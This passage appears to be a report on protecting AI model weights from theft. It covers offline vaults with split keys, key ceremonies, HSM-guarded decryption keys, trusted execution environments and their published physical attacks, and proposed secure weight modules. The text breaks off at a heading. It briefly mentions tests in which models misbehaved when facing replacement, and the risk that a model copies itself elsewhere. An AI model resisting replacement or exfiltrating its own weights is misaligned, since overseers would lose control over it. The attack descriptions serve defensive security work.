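Offline storage protects best against theft when the offline copy is the only one left. An offline backup of a model in service does little to prevent theft, because a thief can target the running copies instead. It mainly protects the company from losing the model, for example if a saboteur wipes its servers. Because deleted copies can't be stolen, the company should delete most old checkpoints rather than store them offline.

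For SL5, RAND recommended that every copy of the weights not in production be kept on an air-gapped network. Those copies would be less well protected than copies on drives in a locked vault, because researchers and training software could still use them.

### Withheld models

A company may still be using a model that it considers too dangerous to release, in which case the weights cannot be kept offline. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November on models that both companies have built but not released. According to a summary of that article, *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can* (Faisal, 2026), staff are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, sell narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models.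 The first two options would both keep the weights in the memory of running processors.

A withheld model may be busier than a public one. The cross-industry group working towards SL5 published the first draft of its standard in March 2026. In that draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues plan mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. They expect such a company to get more and more of its models' value from internal research, and less from serving customers. If a withheld model does research around the clock, its weights are no more offline than a public chatbot's.

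### Anthropic's promise to preserve old models

Retired models are a better fit for offline storage. Anthropic committed in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has released, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It wants to be able to make old models available again. Its reasons include research on past models, users' attachment to them, and tests in which some models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

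Anthropic did not say how it would store the weights or who could restore them, so its promise is evidence that a company will hold idle weights for decades, but not that it will hold them offline.

A retired model may also stay in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to all paying users of its website, and to others on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Opus 3 is an exception for now, because the cost of serving models rises roughly in line with their number and Anthropic can't keep all of them running. Most retired models could therefore go into a vault.

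### How a vault for weights could work

A company could borrow most of ICANN's arrangements for the DNS root key. A workable scheme might have six steps:

1. **Encrypt the weights.** On a machine with no network connection, staff encrypt the weights with a new 256-bit key, record a hash of the file, and write the encrypted file to two sets of drives. A model the size of Kimi K3 fits on one ordinary hard drive.
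2. **Separate the copies.** Each set goes to a vault at a different site, so that one fire or flood can't destroy both.
3. **Split the key.** Staff divide the key into seven Shamir shares, any five of which can rebuild it, and erase the original. Seven custodians hold the shares, and none of them can open a vault.
4. **Delete the other copies.** Staff search the company's servers for remaining copies, including compressed versions and late checkpoints. If they miss one, a thief can ignore the vault.
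5. **Write a restoration script.** It sets out who must approve a restoration, which machine will receive the weights, and when staff must erase them again.
6. **Test the recovery.** Once a year, the custodians rebuild the key on an offline machine. Staff decrypt the file, compare its hash with the recorded one, and wipe the machine.

Little of this is new. RAND's list of controls for model weights includes regular backups in secure locations, encryption, and integrity checks with hashes and digital signatures. Sample procedures from ComplianceForge, a vendor of security documents, cover separate storage for critical backups, an alternate site, dual authorisation, and test restorations that use only a sample of the data. Sampling would suit weights because staff could check that the key and drives work without decrypting the whole model.

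The yearly test makes losing the key much less likely. Suppose each share has a 2% chance per year of getting lost or becoming unreadable, independently of the others. If nobody checks for ten years, there is about a 12% chance that three or more of the seven shares are gone, which leaves too few to rebuild the key. If the custodians check every year and issue a fresh set of shares whenever one is missing, the risk over the same ten years falls to about 0.3%. Both figures are probably too low, because real losses are less independent than this. For example, a company might lay off several custodians at once.

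The stakes are also higher than for ICANN's recovery shares, because there may be no other copy of a vaulted model's key. At SL5, RAND wanted no alternative way to recover keys that protect weights, even if that meant losing the data forever. This leaves no recovery method for a thief to exploit, but a company that has promised to preserve a model has to be very sure of its custodians.

An HSM can sign with an offline root key without releasing it, but restoring vaulted weights always creates a readable copy that needs as much protection as any other running model. Restoring weights is therefore more like rebuilding the DNS root key from its backup than like an ordinary signing. That is a good reason to require the five-of-seven quorum that ICANN uses for recovery rather than its three-of-seven quorum for signing.

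Some models may be too dangerous to keep even this way. Haggstrom points out in *On model weight preservation* that developers often discover new capabilities months after a model's release. If a model turned out to be able to help with biological weapons, for example, preserving its weights might be reckless, because someone could steal them or the model could copy itself elsewhere. A reader replied that the developer could keep the model in an air-gapped facility for study and set a date for its permanent deletion.

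Splitting the key makes that kind of deletion fairly easy. Once the custodians destroy three of the seven shares, nobody can decrypt the drives in either vault or any copies already stolen from them. This fails if someone has secretly kept the key or an unencrypted copy. Deletion is the safer choice for an extremely dangerous model with little research value, but it works only if the company knows where all the copies are.

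### Ceremonies for live weights

Weights in daily use can't be kept offline, but a company can still hold something like a key ceremony for rare decisions about them. The most important are whether to copy the weights to a new site, approve software that can read them, or change who has access. Like a root signature, each decision permits many later actions that nobody will check by hand.

The basic rule is that no one should be able to make such a decision alone. At SL3, RAND wanted several people, including a senior executive, to approve each copying of the full weights, and at least two to approve any change to sensitive code. The system must not let anyone bypass the rule, for example by forcing a change through or opening the files directly. Thiergart and colleagues require two people to authorise operations on protected weights, including a custodian from the most thoroughly vetted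 group of staff.

The custodian requirement narrows a spy's options. RAND suggested that at most 20 people should be able to copy the weights. If any two of them could approve a copy, the spy would have 190 pairs to choose from. If at least one of the two must be one of, say, four custodians, only 70 pairs remain. The spy still needs just two people, so a larger quorum makes sense for copying weights to a new site. A company does this rarely enough that it can gather five or six people each time.

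Two approvals don't always come from two people. An attacker who took over several employees' computers overnight could propose a change from one and approve it from another. At SL4, RAND therefore recommended at least 24 hours between a proposed change to the software around the weights and its approval, so that others would have time to notice and block it. AI agents that work through employees' accounts create a similar problem. Requiring each approver to touch a physical security key would help, since software can't do that.

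Removing access should be easier than granting it. If a company suspects an employee of spying, one security officer should be able to lock that person out without waiting for a quorum.

A script lists exactly what the participants are approving. For new software, it should include the hash of the version that the reviewers read, so the participants can check that the same version goes onto the servers. Thiergart and colleagues allow only tested and signed code in a Weight Enclave, the isolated network segment that holds the readable weights, and ban interactive coding there. Otherwise a researcher could type in a program that no one had reviewed.

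For a new site, the ceremony script can cover the shipment of the drives. Thiergart and colleagues don't allow direct network links between Weight Enclaves, and they require encrypted physical media for any transfer too large for an enclave's outbound limit. Staff could count and seal the drives before they leave, and the receiving site could check the seals and hashes. The custodians would release the key only after those checks, so a thief who robbed the courier would get only encrypted data. The script should also cap the number of running copies at the new site. Software could then load weights onto replacement servers without a new ceremony each time, as long as the site stayed under the cap.

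Witnesses and recordings need more adaptation. ICANN can broadcast its ceremonies because its security doesn't depend on hiding them, but footage from an AI company could help a thief by revealing its buildings, equipment and custodians. The company could instead invite an outside witness who is bound to secrecy. It could also publish a hash of each recording so that an auditor could later check whether anyone had altered it. At SL4, RAND called for hardware that makes monitoring logs impossible to edit, such as a one-way link to a separate network, which would have helped DigiNotar's investigators.

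### Who may take part

A two-person rule fails if both people are dishonest, so Thiergart and colleagues also set rules for vetting staff. They sort jobs into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, with stricter conditions at each step:

| Level | Conditions |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Background disclosure, non-disclosure agreement, consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts, and limits on second jobs |
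| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and their referees, and notice of travel |
| SenL-5, weight custodians | Also special custodian rules, intensive monitoring, and restrictions after leaving the company |

Only people at SenL-5 may enter the protected areas unescorted, and at least two authorised people must be present at all times. This could be expensive at a large site, because if hardware fails every day, a custodian has to escort each technician without SenL-5 clearance who comes to replace it.

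The company repeats the vetting every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5. RAND was stricter and wanted extensive screening every six months for anyone with access to the weights, even at SL3. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have access. Some thought that weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

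More frequent checks may not help much if a company can't see the relevant records. A private employer has no access to intelligence files, and a foreign agency can prepare a recruit with a clean history. For this reason, the June update of the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* (2026) offers two routes. A company can apply the five levels by itself, or work with a government that investigates staff under its own authority. The government route gives the strongest assurance but may need new laws.

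AI companies have disclosed much less about their own practice. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic listed two-party authorisation for access to model weights among its security controls. This should make theft harder for a single disgruntled employee, but the company's August 2026 risk report still put sophisticated insiders out of scope. Security chiefs from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the SL5 draft, though Thiergart and colleagues note that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. They want companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, so the draft describes what companies would need to do rather than what they do now.

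### Why each request can't have a ceremony

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and two people must each spend a minute approving every one. That is two million minutes of work, or about 4,200 eight-hour shifts, every day. Customers would also have to wait for approvers, and an AI agent that makes hundreds of requests during one task would hardly be usable.

The approvers wouldn't achieve much either, because a prompt, unlike the file at an ICANN ceremony, has no correct version to compare it with. One question from a distillation campaign can look exactly like a student's homework question, and the campaign's pattern appears only across thousands of requests.

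People therefore have to approve the software that handles requests and let it apply the rules to each request, much as a certificate authority leaves daily signing to a subordinate key. The ceremony can make it harder to install software that leaks weights, but it can't prevent customers from misusing a model through software that works as intended.

### Who would enforce the rules

Browser makers can stop trusting a certificate authority that breaks the rules, but nobody has equivalent power over an AI company, because its model works equally well whether or not its custodians followed the ceremony script.

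The SL5 draft doesn't fill this gap. It lets a company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit its protected facilities. The standard's list of unresolved issues, *Open Questions*, includes whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. There is reason to doubt it, because an officer who refuses to accredit a building may delay their employer's most important project.

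Governments are the most likely substitute for browser makers. In July 2026, Illinois enacted a law that requires large frontier AI developers to undergo annual independent audits starting in 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law of this kind.

The audits' value for weight security will depend on what the auditors test. ICANN's auditors check whether ICANN followed its own stated controls. If auditors in Illinois do the same, a developer with vague rules on access to weights could pass far more easily than one with a detailed ceremony script, which creates many more ways to fail. To avoid rewarding vagueness, auditors would need a common set of minimum rules, like the Baseline Requirements for certificate authorities.

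A useful test would compare the record of approved copies with the copies that exist. DigiNotar first noticed its false certificates through a similar comparison. An auditor could search a company's storage and servers for weights and ask for the approval behind each copy. The search would miss a copy that had already been stolen and moved elsewhere, but it could find a forgotten checkpoint on a poorly guarded server before a thief does.

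## Can a hardware security module guard the key that decrypts the weights?

An HSM is too small to hold a large model's weights, but it can guard a 32-byte key that encrypts them all. The difficulty starts when a server has to run the model. An HSM can sign with a key without releasing it, but it can't run the model, so it has to give the server the means to decrypt the weights.

The US government has recommended this use of HSMs since April 2024. NSA's *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the agency wrote with six other US and allied agencies, advises organisations to encrypt stored weights and keep the keys in an HSM "for later on-demand decryption". It also advises them to archive an encrypted copy of each release and keep the key elsewhere, so that an intruder can't find both in one place. NSA (2024) says in its press release that the guidance is meant for owners of national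 security systems and for defence companies that run models developed by someone else. The guidance does not explain how a server should get the key from the HSM.

*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now called Irregular), sets out a design for that step.

### From the stored file to a running model

The basic method is envelope encryption. A data key encrypts the weights, and a wrapping key, which stays in the HSM, encrypts the data key.

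Decryption on the server takes place in a trusted execution environment (TEE), which isolates and encrypts its memory and is meant to keep even the operating system and the machine's administrators from reading it. A TEE can also produce an attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that identifies the device and the software running on it.

With an HSM holding the wrapping key, the process has eight steps:

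1. The developer generates a random 256-bit data key and encrypts the weights with it.
2. The HSM encrypts the data key with the wrapping key. The developer stores the result next to the encrypted weights and erases the readable data key.
3. When a server needs to run the model, an operator starts a program called a loader in a TEE on that server. The loader copies in the encrypted weights.
4. The loader creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs an attestation that contains a hash of the loader and the temporary public key.
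5. The loader sends the attestation and the encrypted data key to the developer's key server, the computer that controls access to the HSM.
6. The key server checks the signature on the attestation and compares the hash with a list of approved loaders.
7. If both checks succeed, the HSM decrypts the data key and encrypts it again with the temporary public key. The key server sends the result back.
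8. The loader recovers the data key with the temporary private key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE and starts the model.

The messages in steps 5 and 7 pass through software that the cloud company controls. That software can block them, but it can't read the data key, because only the loader has the temporary private key.

Step 6 resembles a browser's check of a website. The chip has its own signing key, and a chain of certificates connects that key to a root key. The root key belongs to the chip's manufacturer, such as Intel or AMD, rather than to a certificate authority.

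The loader contains no secrets, so the developer can let anyone inspect it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also point out that one loader can run many models and might not need frequent changes. The developer can therefore approve each new version in a ceremony and expect to hold few ceremonies.

### What the developer gains

Envelope encryption makes stored copies of the weights useless to anyone without the key. The developer can therefore keep the encrypted weights in ordinary cloud storage and put its strictest controls around one small device, the hardware security module that guards the key.

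The wrapping key is also used far less often than the weights. The server reads the weights for every token but needs the data key only when it loads them. For especially risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key server offline, or "cold", and connecting it only when a server has to decrypt the weights.

A service that runs 90 copies of a model, each restarting once a month, needs about three key releases a day. Two custodians could approve each release by hand, although they could never approve a million customer requests that way. If the developer connected the key server for only a short time each morning, a copy that stopped would wait half a day on average, so one or two of the 90 copies would be idle at any moment. That loss of capacity is fairly small, but it would be much larger for a service that adds and removes copies as demand changes through the day.

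Keeping the wrapping key mostly offline is the closest a served model comes to root key custody. The wrapping key releases a data key that lets a server work for weeks, just as an offline root key signs a subordinate key that then works for years.

As with a vaulted model, destroying the keys makes every encrypted copy unusable, including stolen ones. NSA similarly advises organisations to delete keys irretrievably once a process no longer needs them. Destroying the keys does not protect weights that a server has already decrypted.

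Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could steal the encrypted weights now and decrypt them after a breach of the key server or a breakthrough in code-breaking. The encryption of the weights is probably not the weakest point, because nobody knows a practical attack on this kind of 256-bit key, even with a quantum computer. The message in step 7 may be weaker. If the temporary key pair uses RSA, someone who recorded that message could recover the data key once a large enough quantum computer exists. The developer should therefore use a quantum-resistant method for the temporary keys from the start.

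Encryption methods also limit how much data a user can safely encrypt in one go, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that weights are more likely than most data to exceed these limits. AES-GCM, for example, can encrypt at most about 69 gigabytes as a single message, so the developer would have to divide Kimi K3 into at least 23 pieces.

### One wrong release gives away the model

An attacker who successfully misuses a wrapping key held in an HSM even once gets a data key, and with it the whole model, so a single misuse is as bad as theft of the wrapping key. Misuse of a signing key is easier to recover from, because the attacker gets only signatures and the owner can revoke whatever those signatures certified.

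The rules for releasing the data key therefore matter as much as the HSM. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a hypothetical attack in which someone takes over an administrator's account at a cloud company. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, looks up which key protects them, edits the release rules to include themselves, and requests decryption. The HSM works correctly throughout the attack. To prevent it, the company should require at least as many people to change the rules as to use the key.

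Old loaders are another weakness. Suppose version 3 of a loader has a flaw that lets an attacker run their own code inside the TEE, and the developer replaces it with version 4. If version 3 stays on the list of approved loaders, the attacker can start it on a machine they control, obtain the data key and then use the flaw. The developer has to remove a flawed version from the list immediately, even though servers still running it will be unable to restart.

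A matching hash also shows only that the server is running the approved file, not that the file does what reviewers think it does. An attacker who controls the computer that builds the loader could insert malicious code after the review, and the developer would approve the hash of the malicious version. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a reproducible build, in which anyone who starts from the same source code gets an identical file. Several people can then build the loader separately and compare results, much as the participants in an ICANN ceremony compare the list of words.

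Attestation also gives little information about where the server is. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) summarises work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted connection. A client can verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways to tie the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected products include Meta's system for private AI processing in WhatsApp.

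A key server that relied on the same protocol could send the data key to the wrong machine. An AI company can reduce this risk more easily than WhatsApp's users can, because it knows which machines it has bought or rented. It can keep a list of the chips in those machines and release the data key only to them.

### Where the wrapping key should be

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places for the system that holds the wrapping key:

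| Location | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | It may already support checks on TEEs | The cloud company, or someone who takes over an administrator's account, could change the release rules |
| A machine that the developer owns | Nobody at the cloud company can change the rules | The developer has to build the system, check attestations correctly and secure a connection from outside |
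| Inside the TEE that runs the model | The key never leaves the TEE | It is hard to build, and some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key |

An HSM fits the second option best. The developer can keep the HSM in its own building, under its own quorum, even if the model runs on rented servers.

For SL4 and SL5, RAND recommended the third option, generating and storing the key inside the TEE, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic take this to rule out the other two locations. That way, no outside device ever releases the key. But RAND also assumed that the TEE would be protected against physical attacks, and commercial TEEs are not. Until that changes, an HSM with a strong case and a tamper response is probably the safer place for a wrapping key, though the data key still has to enter the TEE each time the model starts.

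### Getting the weights into an accelerator

The eight steps end with the weights in a TEE on the server's main processor, but the model runs on accelerators, usually graphics processors. Unless the TEE extends to the accelerators, the weights leave its protection as soon as the model starts running.

NVIDIA has the best-documented support. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the main processor and the accelerator each produce an attestation. The hardware encrypts the link between them and, on servers with several accelerators, the links between accelerators. The accelerator releases the session keys only after the attestations pass verification.

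Support has improved with each generation. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), a study of the speed of such systems, explains that a customer using several NVIDIA Hopper accelerators together had to take every accelerator in the server. With the newer Blackwell B300, the operator can divide a server into protected groups of one, two, four or eight accelerators. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA has designed this protection into every component of its next generation, Rubin.

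The position at the other large suppliers is more mixed:

- **AMD** has a TEE called SEV-SNP in its main processors. According to VentureBeat, AMD has put open standards for connecting accelerators first in its Helios AI racks, in contrast to NVIDIA's approach.
- **Google** offers TEEs called Confidential VMs on its cloud, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic.
- **Amazon** offers TEEs called Nitro Enclaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that Amazon designed the underlying system to keep its own operators out entirely, and that an outside firm has checked this.

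Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium, but it is less clear how much of the eight-step design works on those chips. A developer can attach an accelerator with no TEE of its own to a TEE on the main processor, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this is not fully secure, because the weights travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Intel is trying to fix this with TDX Connect, which its *Confidential Computing* describes as a secure channel from Intel's TEE to accelerators from any manufacturer that supports the standard connection.

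### The cost in speed

In the CloakLM paper, Jain and colleagues put the delay from this kind of protection at roughly 10% to 20% and say that most inference therefore runs without it. If each token took 10% to 20% longer, a service that produced 118 tokens a second, as vLLM's did for Kimi K3, would produce between 98 and 107.

The slowdown depends on what the server is doing. *The Serialized Bridge* reports that on Hopper, work that was mostly calculation ran at close to normal speed, while work that moved a lot of data between the main processor and the accelerator slowed down. Encryption on that link explains the difference. A language model's weights cross the link only once, when the service starts.

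The accelerator's own memory is not encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes the weights as protected the whole time they are in it, and Jain and colleagues explain that the hardware does this by blocking unauthorised programs from reading the memory. But someone who could read the memory chips directly, or get round the access controls, would get usable weights. The accelerator can run at nearly full speed partly because it doesn't have to decrypt the weights each time it reads them.

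Jain and colleagues think that encrypting this memory would slow the accelerator too much. Naskar (2026), in *TESSERA*, is more optimistic, at least for small devices. In Naskar's design, the weights stay encrypted in memory, and circuits decrypt each small piece on its way into the chip. Naskar projects a loss of only 1.6% because the circuits can prepare for the decryption while the chip waits for the data. However, nobody has built the chip, and the projection is for memory that supplies 22 gigabytes a second. A single stack of high-bandwidth memory can be more than 70 times as fast, so a data-centre accelerator would need far more decryption circuits.

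CloakLM instead shuffles the weights around the accelerator's memory, so a thief who copies the raw memory would have to put them back in order. It needs no new hardware and barely slows the model. Jain and colleagues present it as a way to make theft harder, not as a replacement for encryption, and an attacker who takes over the server's own software can find out where the weights are.

### What the SL5 draft still finds missing

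Thiergart and colleagues list several gaps between commercial accelerators and what SL5 would need. The first is that Blackwell depends on the TEE in the main processor to isolate its memory and check its code, so an attacker who breaks that TEE can endanger the accelerator too. The SL5 draft calls for an accelerator that can block access to its memory whatever the main processor does, and that stores its own keys where the rest of the server can't reach them.

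They also point out that current accelerators have no defence against what they call composition attacks. Suppose the developer has approved one small program that copies data from one part of the accelerator's memory to another, and a second that sends data from an output area to the main processor. Both are needed to run the model. An attacker who can choose the order in which programs run might use the first to copy weights into the output area and the second to send them out. Checking each program's signature doesn't prevent this, because both signatures are valid. The accelerator would also have to check the sequence, or the developer would have to combine the steps into larger programs that can't be rearranged harmfully.

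A large model runs on many accelerators at once, and the links between them are another weak spot. *The Serialized Bridge* found that a customer can verify the accelerators but not the software that manages the switches between them, or the tables that determine where those switches send data. The study also left connections between separate servers to future work, and a model too large for one server depends on them.

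### Physical attacks on TEEs

The SL5 draft's other main complaint is that chip makers exclude physical attacks from the threats their TEEs should resist. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) notes that this has always been so. The exclusion mattered less when such attacks seemed expensive. The team behind TEE.fail, one of three attacks published in the autumn of 2025, wrote that earlier work had put the equipment at around $170,000. Researchers have since done it for much less:

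| Attack | Published | Result | Equipment | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Read and changed protected data on Intel's SGX, and planted backdoors in programs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP | $50 | Intel and AMD: outside the threat model |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | Extracted the key that an Intel SGX server uses to sign attestations | Up to $1,000 | Intel: outside the threat model |
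| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Extracted secret keys from Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, including attestation keys | Under $1,000 | Intel and AMD: no fix planned. NVIDIA acknowledged the issue |
| DDRop | September 2026 | Read protected memory and forged attestations on Intel's TDX, and interfered with AMD's SEV-SNP | $159 in parts | The researchers informed Intel and AMD before publishing |

Battering RAM and WireTap worked only on servers with DDR4, an older type of memory. SecurityWeek explains that TEE.fail mattered more because it worked with DDR5, which the newest servers use. TEE.fail also affected AI accelerators indirectly, because NVIDIA's protection relies on a TEE in the main processor. SC Media reports that an attacker with stolen attestation keys could defeat that protection. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that the attack takes about three minutes,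 though the attacker must also have taken over the server's operating system.

The DDRop attack went further by changing what the processor reads from memory instead of only observing it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) traces the problem to the amount of memory in a cloud server. To cover that much memory, Intel and AMD left out freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version, so the processor will accept old encrypted data as new. An HSM can avoid this compromise because it has so little memory to protect.

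The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers read a victim's memory only in TDX's default mode. But De Meulemeester and colleagues could forge an attestation even in TDX's stronger optional mode.

The forged attestations are the most worrying result for key release because the attack can happen outside the developer's building. An attacker could buy a server with a genuine chip, tamper with it in private, and forge an attestation that it is running the approved loader. A key server that accepted any genuine chip would then send the data key. The attacker would also need a copy of the encrypted weights and a way to reach the key server, which is another reason to keep the key server offline and limit it to a list of known chips.

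### Is "outside the threat model" a fair reply?

Chip makers have mostly treated physical attacks as out of scope. Intel, AMD and Arm all said this of attacks like Battering RAM (The Hacker News, 2025). AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, a reply to a report from researchers in Belgium, Germany and Britain, says the same and rules out any fix. But AMD has made at least one exception. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack that needs physical access and says the company chose to release protections anyway, starting in December 2025.

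Companies sell TEEs as protection against the cloud provider, whose staff can open the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues say an attacker might get the brief physical access that DDRop requires through technicians who can reach the racks, tampering during delivery, or governments that compel access.

A developer with its own well-guarded building is better protected than one that rents servers. Under the SL5 draft, an attacker would have to get past escorts and a two-person rule. But technicians at a large site open servers constantly, and the attackers at SL5 are states that may be able to tamper with a server before it arrives. They can easily afford equipment that costs $159, and so can the disgruntled employee at SL3.

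Attackers don't always need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that lets someone who controls the server's main software read and change protected memory, or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* also lets privileged software extract data from programs protected by SEV-SNP. Chip makers do promise that a TEE stays secure even if the rest of the server's software is hostile, and both attacks break that promise. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with an update. The key server can then refuse any machine whose attestation shows old firmware, but that doesn't help a developer whose weights were stolen before the flaw became known.

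TEEs are still worth using, because an attacker who takes over a server's operating system can read the weights if no TEE protects them. To get past a TEE, the attacker also needs an unpatched flaw or a few minutes of physical access to the machine. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and elsewhere ranked the use of TEEs for weights and other sensitive parts of AI systems fourth among AI security priorities. Irregular, which helped run the exercise, sells security services to AI companies, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.

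### Whom the developer has to trust

The owner of an HSM depends on a small device and its manufacturer, and the flaws that Ledger found show that this can go wrong. But the owner creates the keys, chooses the quorum, and can lock the device in a safe when nobody needs it. The device also accepts only a short list of commands.

A developer that uses a TEE depends on many more components, including the main processor and its firmware, the accelerator and its driver, the switches between accelerators, the loader, and every software library inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise developers to remove as much of this software as they can, but a program that runs a large model will always be much bigger than one that only signs messages. VentureBeat cites a survey in which 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations, so many organisations may struggle even to check whether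 these components are in order.

The developer also depends on keys that it can't guard. The key server accepts an attestation because a chain of certificates connects it to a chip maker's root key. A developer can film its own key ceremonies and choose its own custodians, but it has to rely on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to protect that root key. If someone stole the key, or a government forced the chip maker to certify a false chip, the false chip's attestation would look genuine. A list of known chips might not help, because the thief could give the false chip the identity of a real one. The key server would approve the request, and the HSM, working as configured, would release the data key.

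## Could an AI accelerator be built to behave like a hardware security module?

An accelerator could protect weights the way an HSM protects a key if it ran the whole model inside a tamper-resistant case and returned only the answers. No ordinary server would then need the readable weights or the key that decrypts them. Such a device is probably feasible for inference, but it is still a proposal. It also wouldn't stop anyone from copying a model's abilities by collecting its answers.

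### The secure weight module

Gekker and colleagues, from Irregular, RAND and several other organisations, call the proposed device a secure weight module (SWM). The basic idea is hardware that can load a model's weights and run the model but cannot output the weights, and it had already come up informally in an online forum.

An ordinary accelerator runs whatever programs the server's main processor sends it, including programs that copy memory. An SWM would have no operating system, no drivers and no general-purpose instructions. It would work roughly like this:

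1. The module sends the developer an attestation, which shows that it is genuine and correctly configured.
2. The developer sends the encrypted weights. The module decrypts them and puts them in a weight store that accepts data only once.
3. A server sends a prompt, which goes into a separate working memory.
4. Fixed circuits read the weights, do the calculations and put the results in the working memory. No circuit copies weights there directly.
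5. The module returns the answer through a small interface.

A separate monitoring circuit would check that the chip performed only valid operations, and sensors would trigger the erasure of secrets if someone tampered with the case.

The module has to run the whole model on each prompt and never return the results of a single layer, because those results can reveal the weights even if the module has no copy command. Suppose one layer's weights are a grid with rows (3, 5) and (2, 7). If an attacker can make the module multiply this grid by the list (1, 0), the result is (3, 2), which is the first column of the weights.

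An SWM's main advantage over a TEE is simplicity, because an attacker would have far fewer components to target. Gekker and colleagues also think engineers might be able to prove mathematically that an SWM's design obeys certain security rules, which is probably impractical for an ordinary graphics processor.

Simplicity also makes the module less useful. It could run models for customers, but a company would still need other hardware to train them. Model designs change quickly, and Petrie and Aarne (2025) estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that adding new features to all the leading accelerators might take one to four years. A chip that supports only the operations in today's models might not be able to run the best models by the time it goes on sale.

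### Heat, repairs and false alarms

Gekker and colleagues describe the weight store as part of the chip's own memory, but a large model won't fit on one chip. Kimi K3 would fill about 33 of the 48-gigabyte memory stacks that sit beside processors. The tamper-resistant case would have to enclose those stacks too, because someone with physical access could otherwise read the weights from them, as Jain and colleagues warn.

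A protective case around a chip this powerful is also hard to cool. Petrie and Aarne put the heat from one modern AI chip at up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater. The solid resin around an nShield's chips would trap that heat. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that much of the research on hardware security has dealt with low-power devices such as smartcards. Both reports are mainly about checking how companies use AI chips, for example under a treaty, but this requires much the same kind of case as protecting model weights.

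Petrie and Aarne consider two places for the protective layer. It could go between the chip and its cooling plate, where it would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. It could also enclose both, but then the heat would have to escape through the enclosure wall. Air could carry the heat out through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path for a probe, or liquid could circulate inside the enclosure and transfer its heat to a second loop at the wall.

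A larger case around a whole tray or rack of accelerators would be easier to design but would complicate repairs. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 34% in a sealed case of eight and 97% in a sealed rack of 72. Opening the case for repairs would give an attacker an opportunity, so Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators instead. Spares suit NVIDIA's 72-processor racks better than Google's grid layout, because NVIDIA's processors connect through central switches, whereas a failed chip in Google's grid disrupts the routes between others.

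If each of 10,000 modules had one false alarm every ten years, the developer would have to deal with nearly three a day, so a module's response to an alarm should be as mild as security allows. To protect secrets, the module only needs to erase its data and keys. The developer can then inspect it and reload the weights. Petrie and Aarne also describe ways to destroy the chip, such as a burst of high voltage or a layer of material that burns through it, but these serve a different goal, which is to prevent any future use of the accelerator.

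### Links between modules and firmware updates

A model too large for one module has to run on several, which must exchange intermediate results at nearly every layer. An attacker who could choose the prompts and read those results might be able to solve for the weights, as in the example with the grid. Each module would therefore have to verify the others and encrypt everything it sent them, fast enough to keep up with the links inside an AI server. HSMs don't have this problem, because a single HSM can produce a signature by itself.

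Firmware updates could also expose the weights. Like an HSM, the module would need updates to fix its flaws, but anyone who can install firmware may be able to install a version that exports the weights. An attacker might not need a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne describe attacks that disturb a chip's voltage at the moment it checks new firmware, so that it accepts a forged version.

In their own design, a device accepts an update only if enough of a chosen group of parties approve it. An AI company could insist on being one of the required parties, so that a government couldn't get a malicious update approved through the chip maker alone. The module could also erase its weights before every update, just as the nShield's owner has to erase unprotected secrets before loosening its configuration. The developer would then check the new version's attestation before reloading the weights.

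A thief might also steal a whole module and use it without opening it. Petrie and Aarne suggest firmware that makes an accelerator stop working unless it regularly receives fresh authorisation. An AI company could use this method to disable a stolen module after a few days, much as an HSM can't sign without its smartcards.

### Could the case keep out a state?

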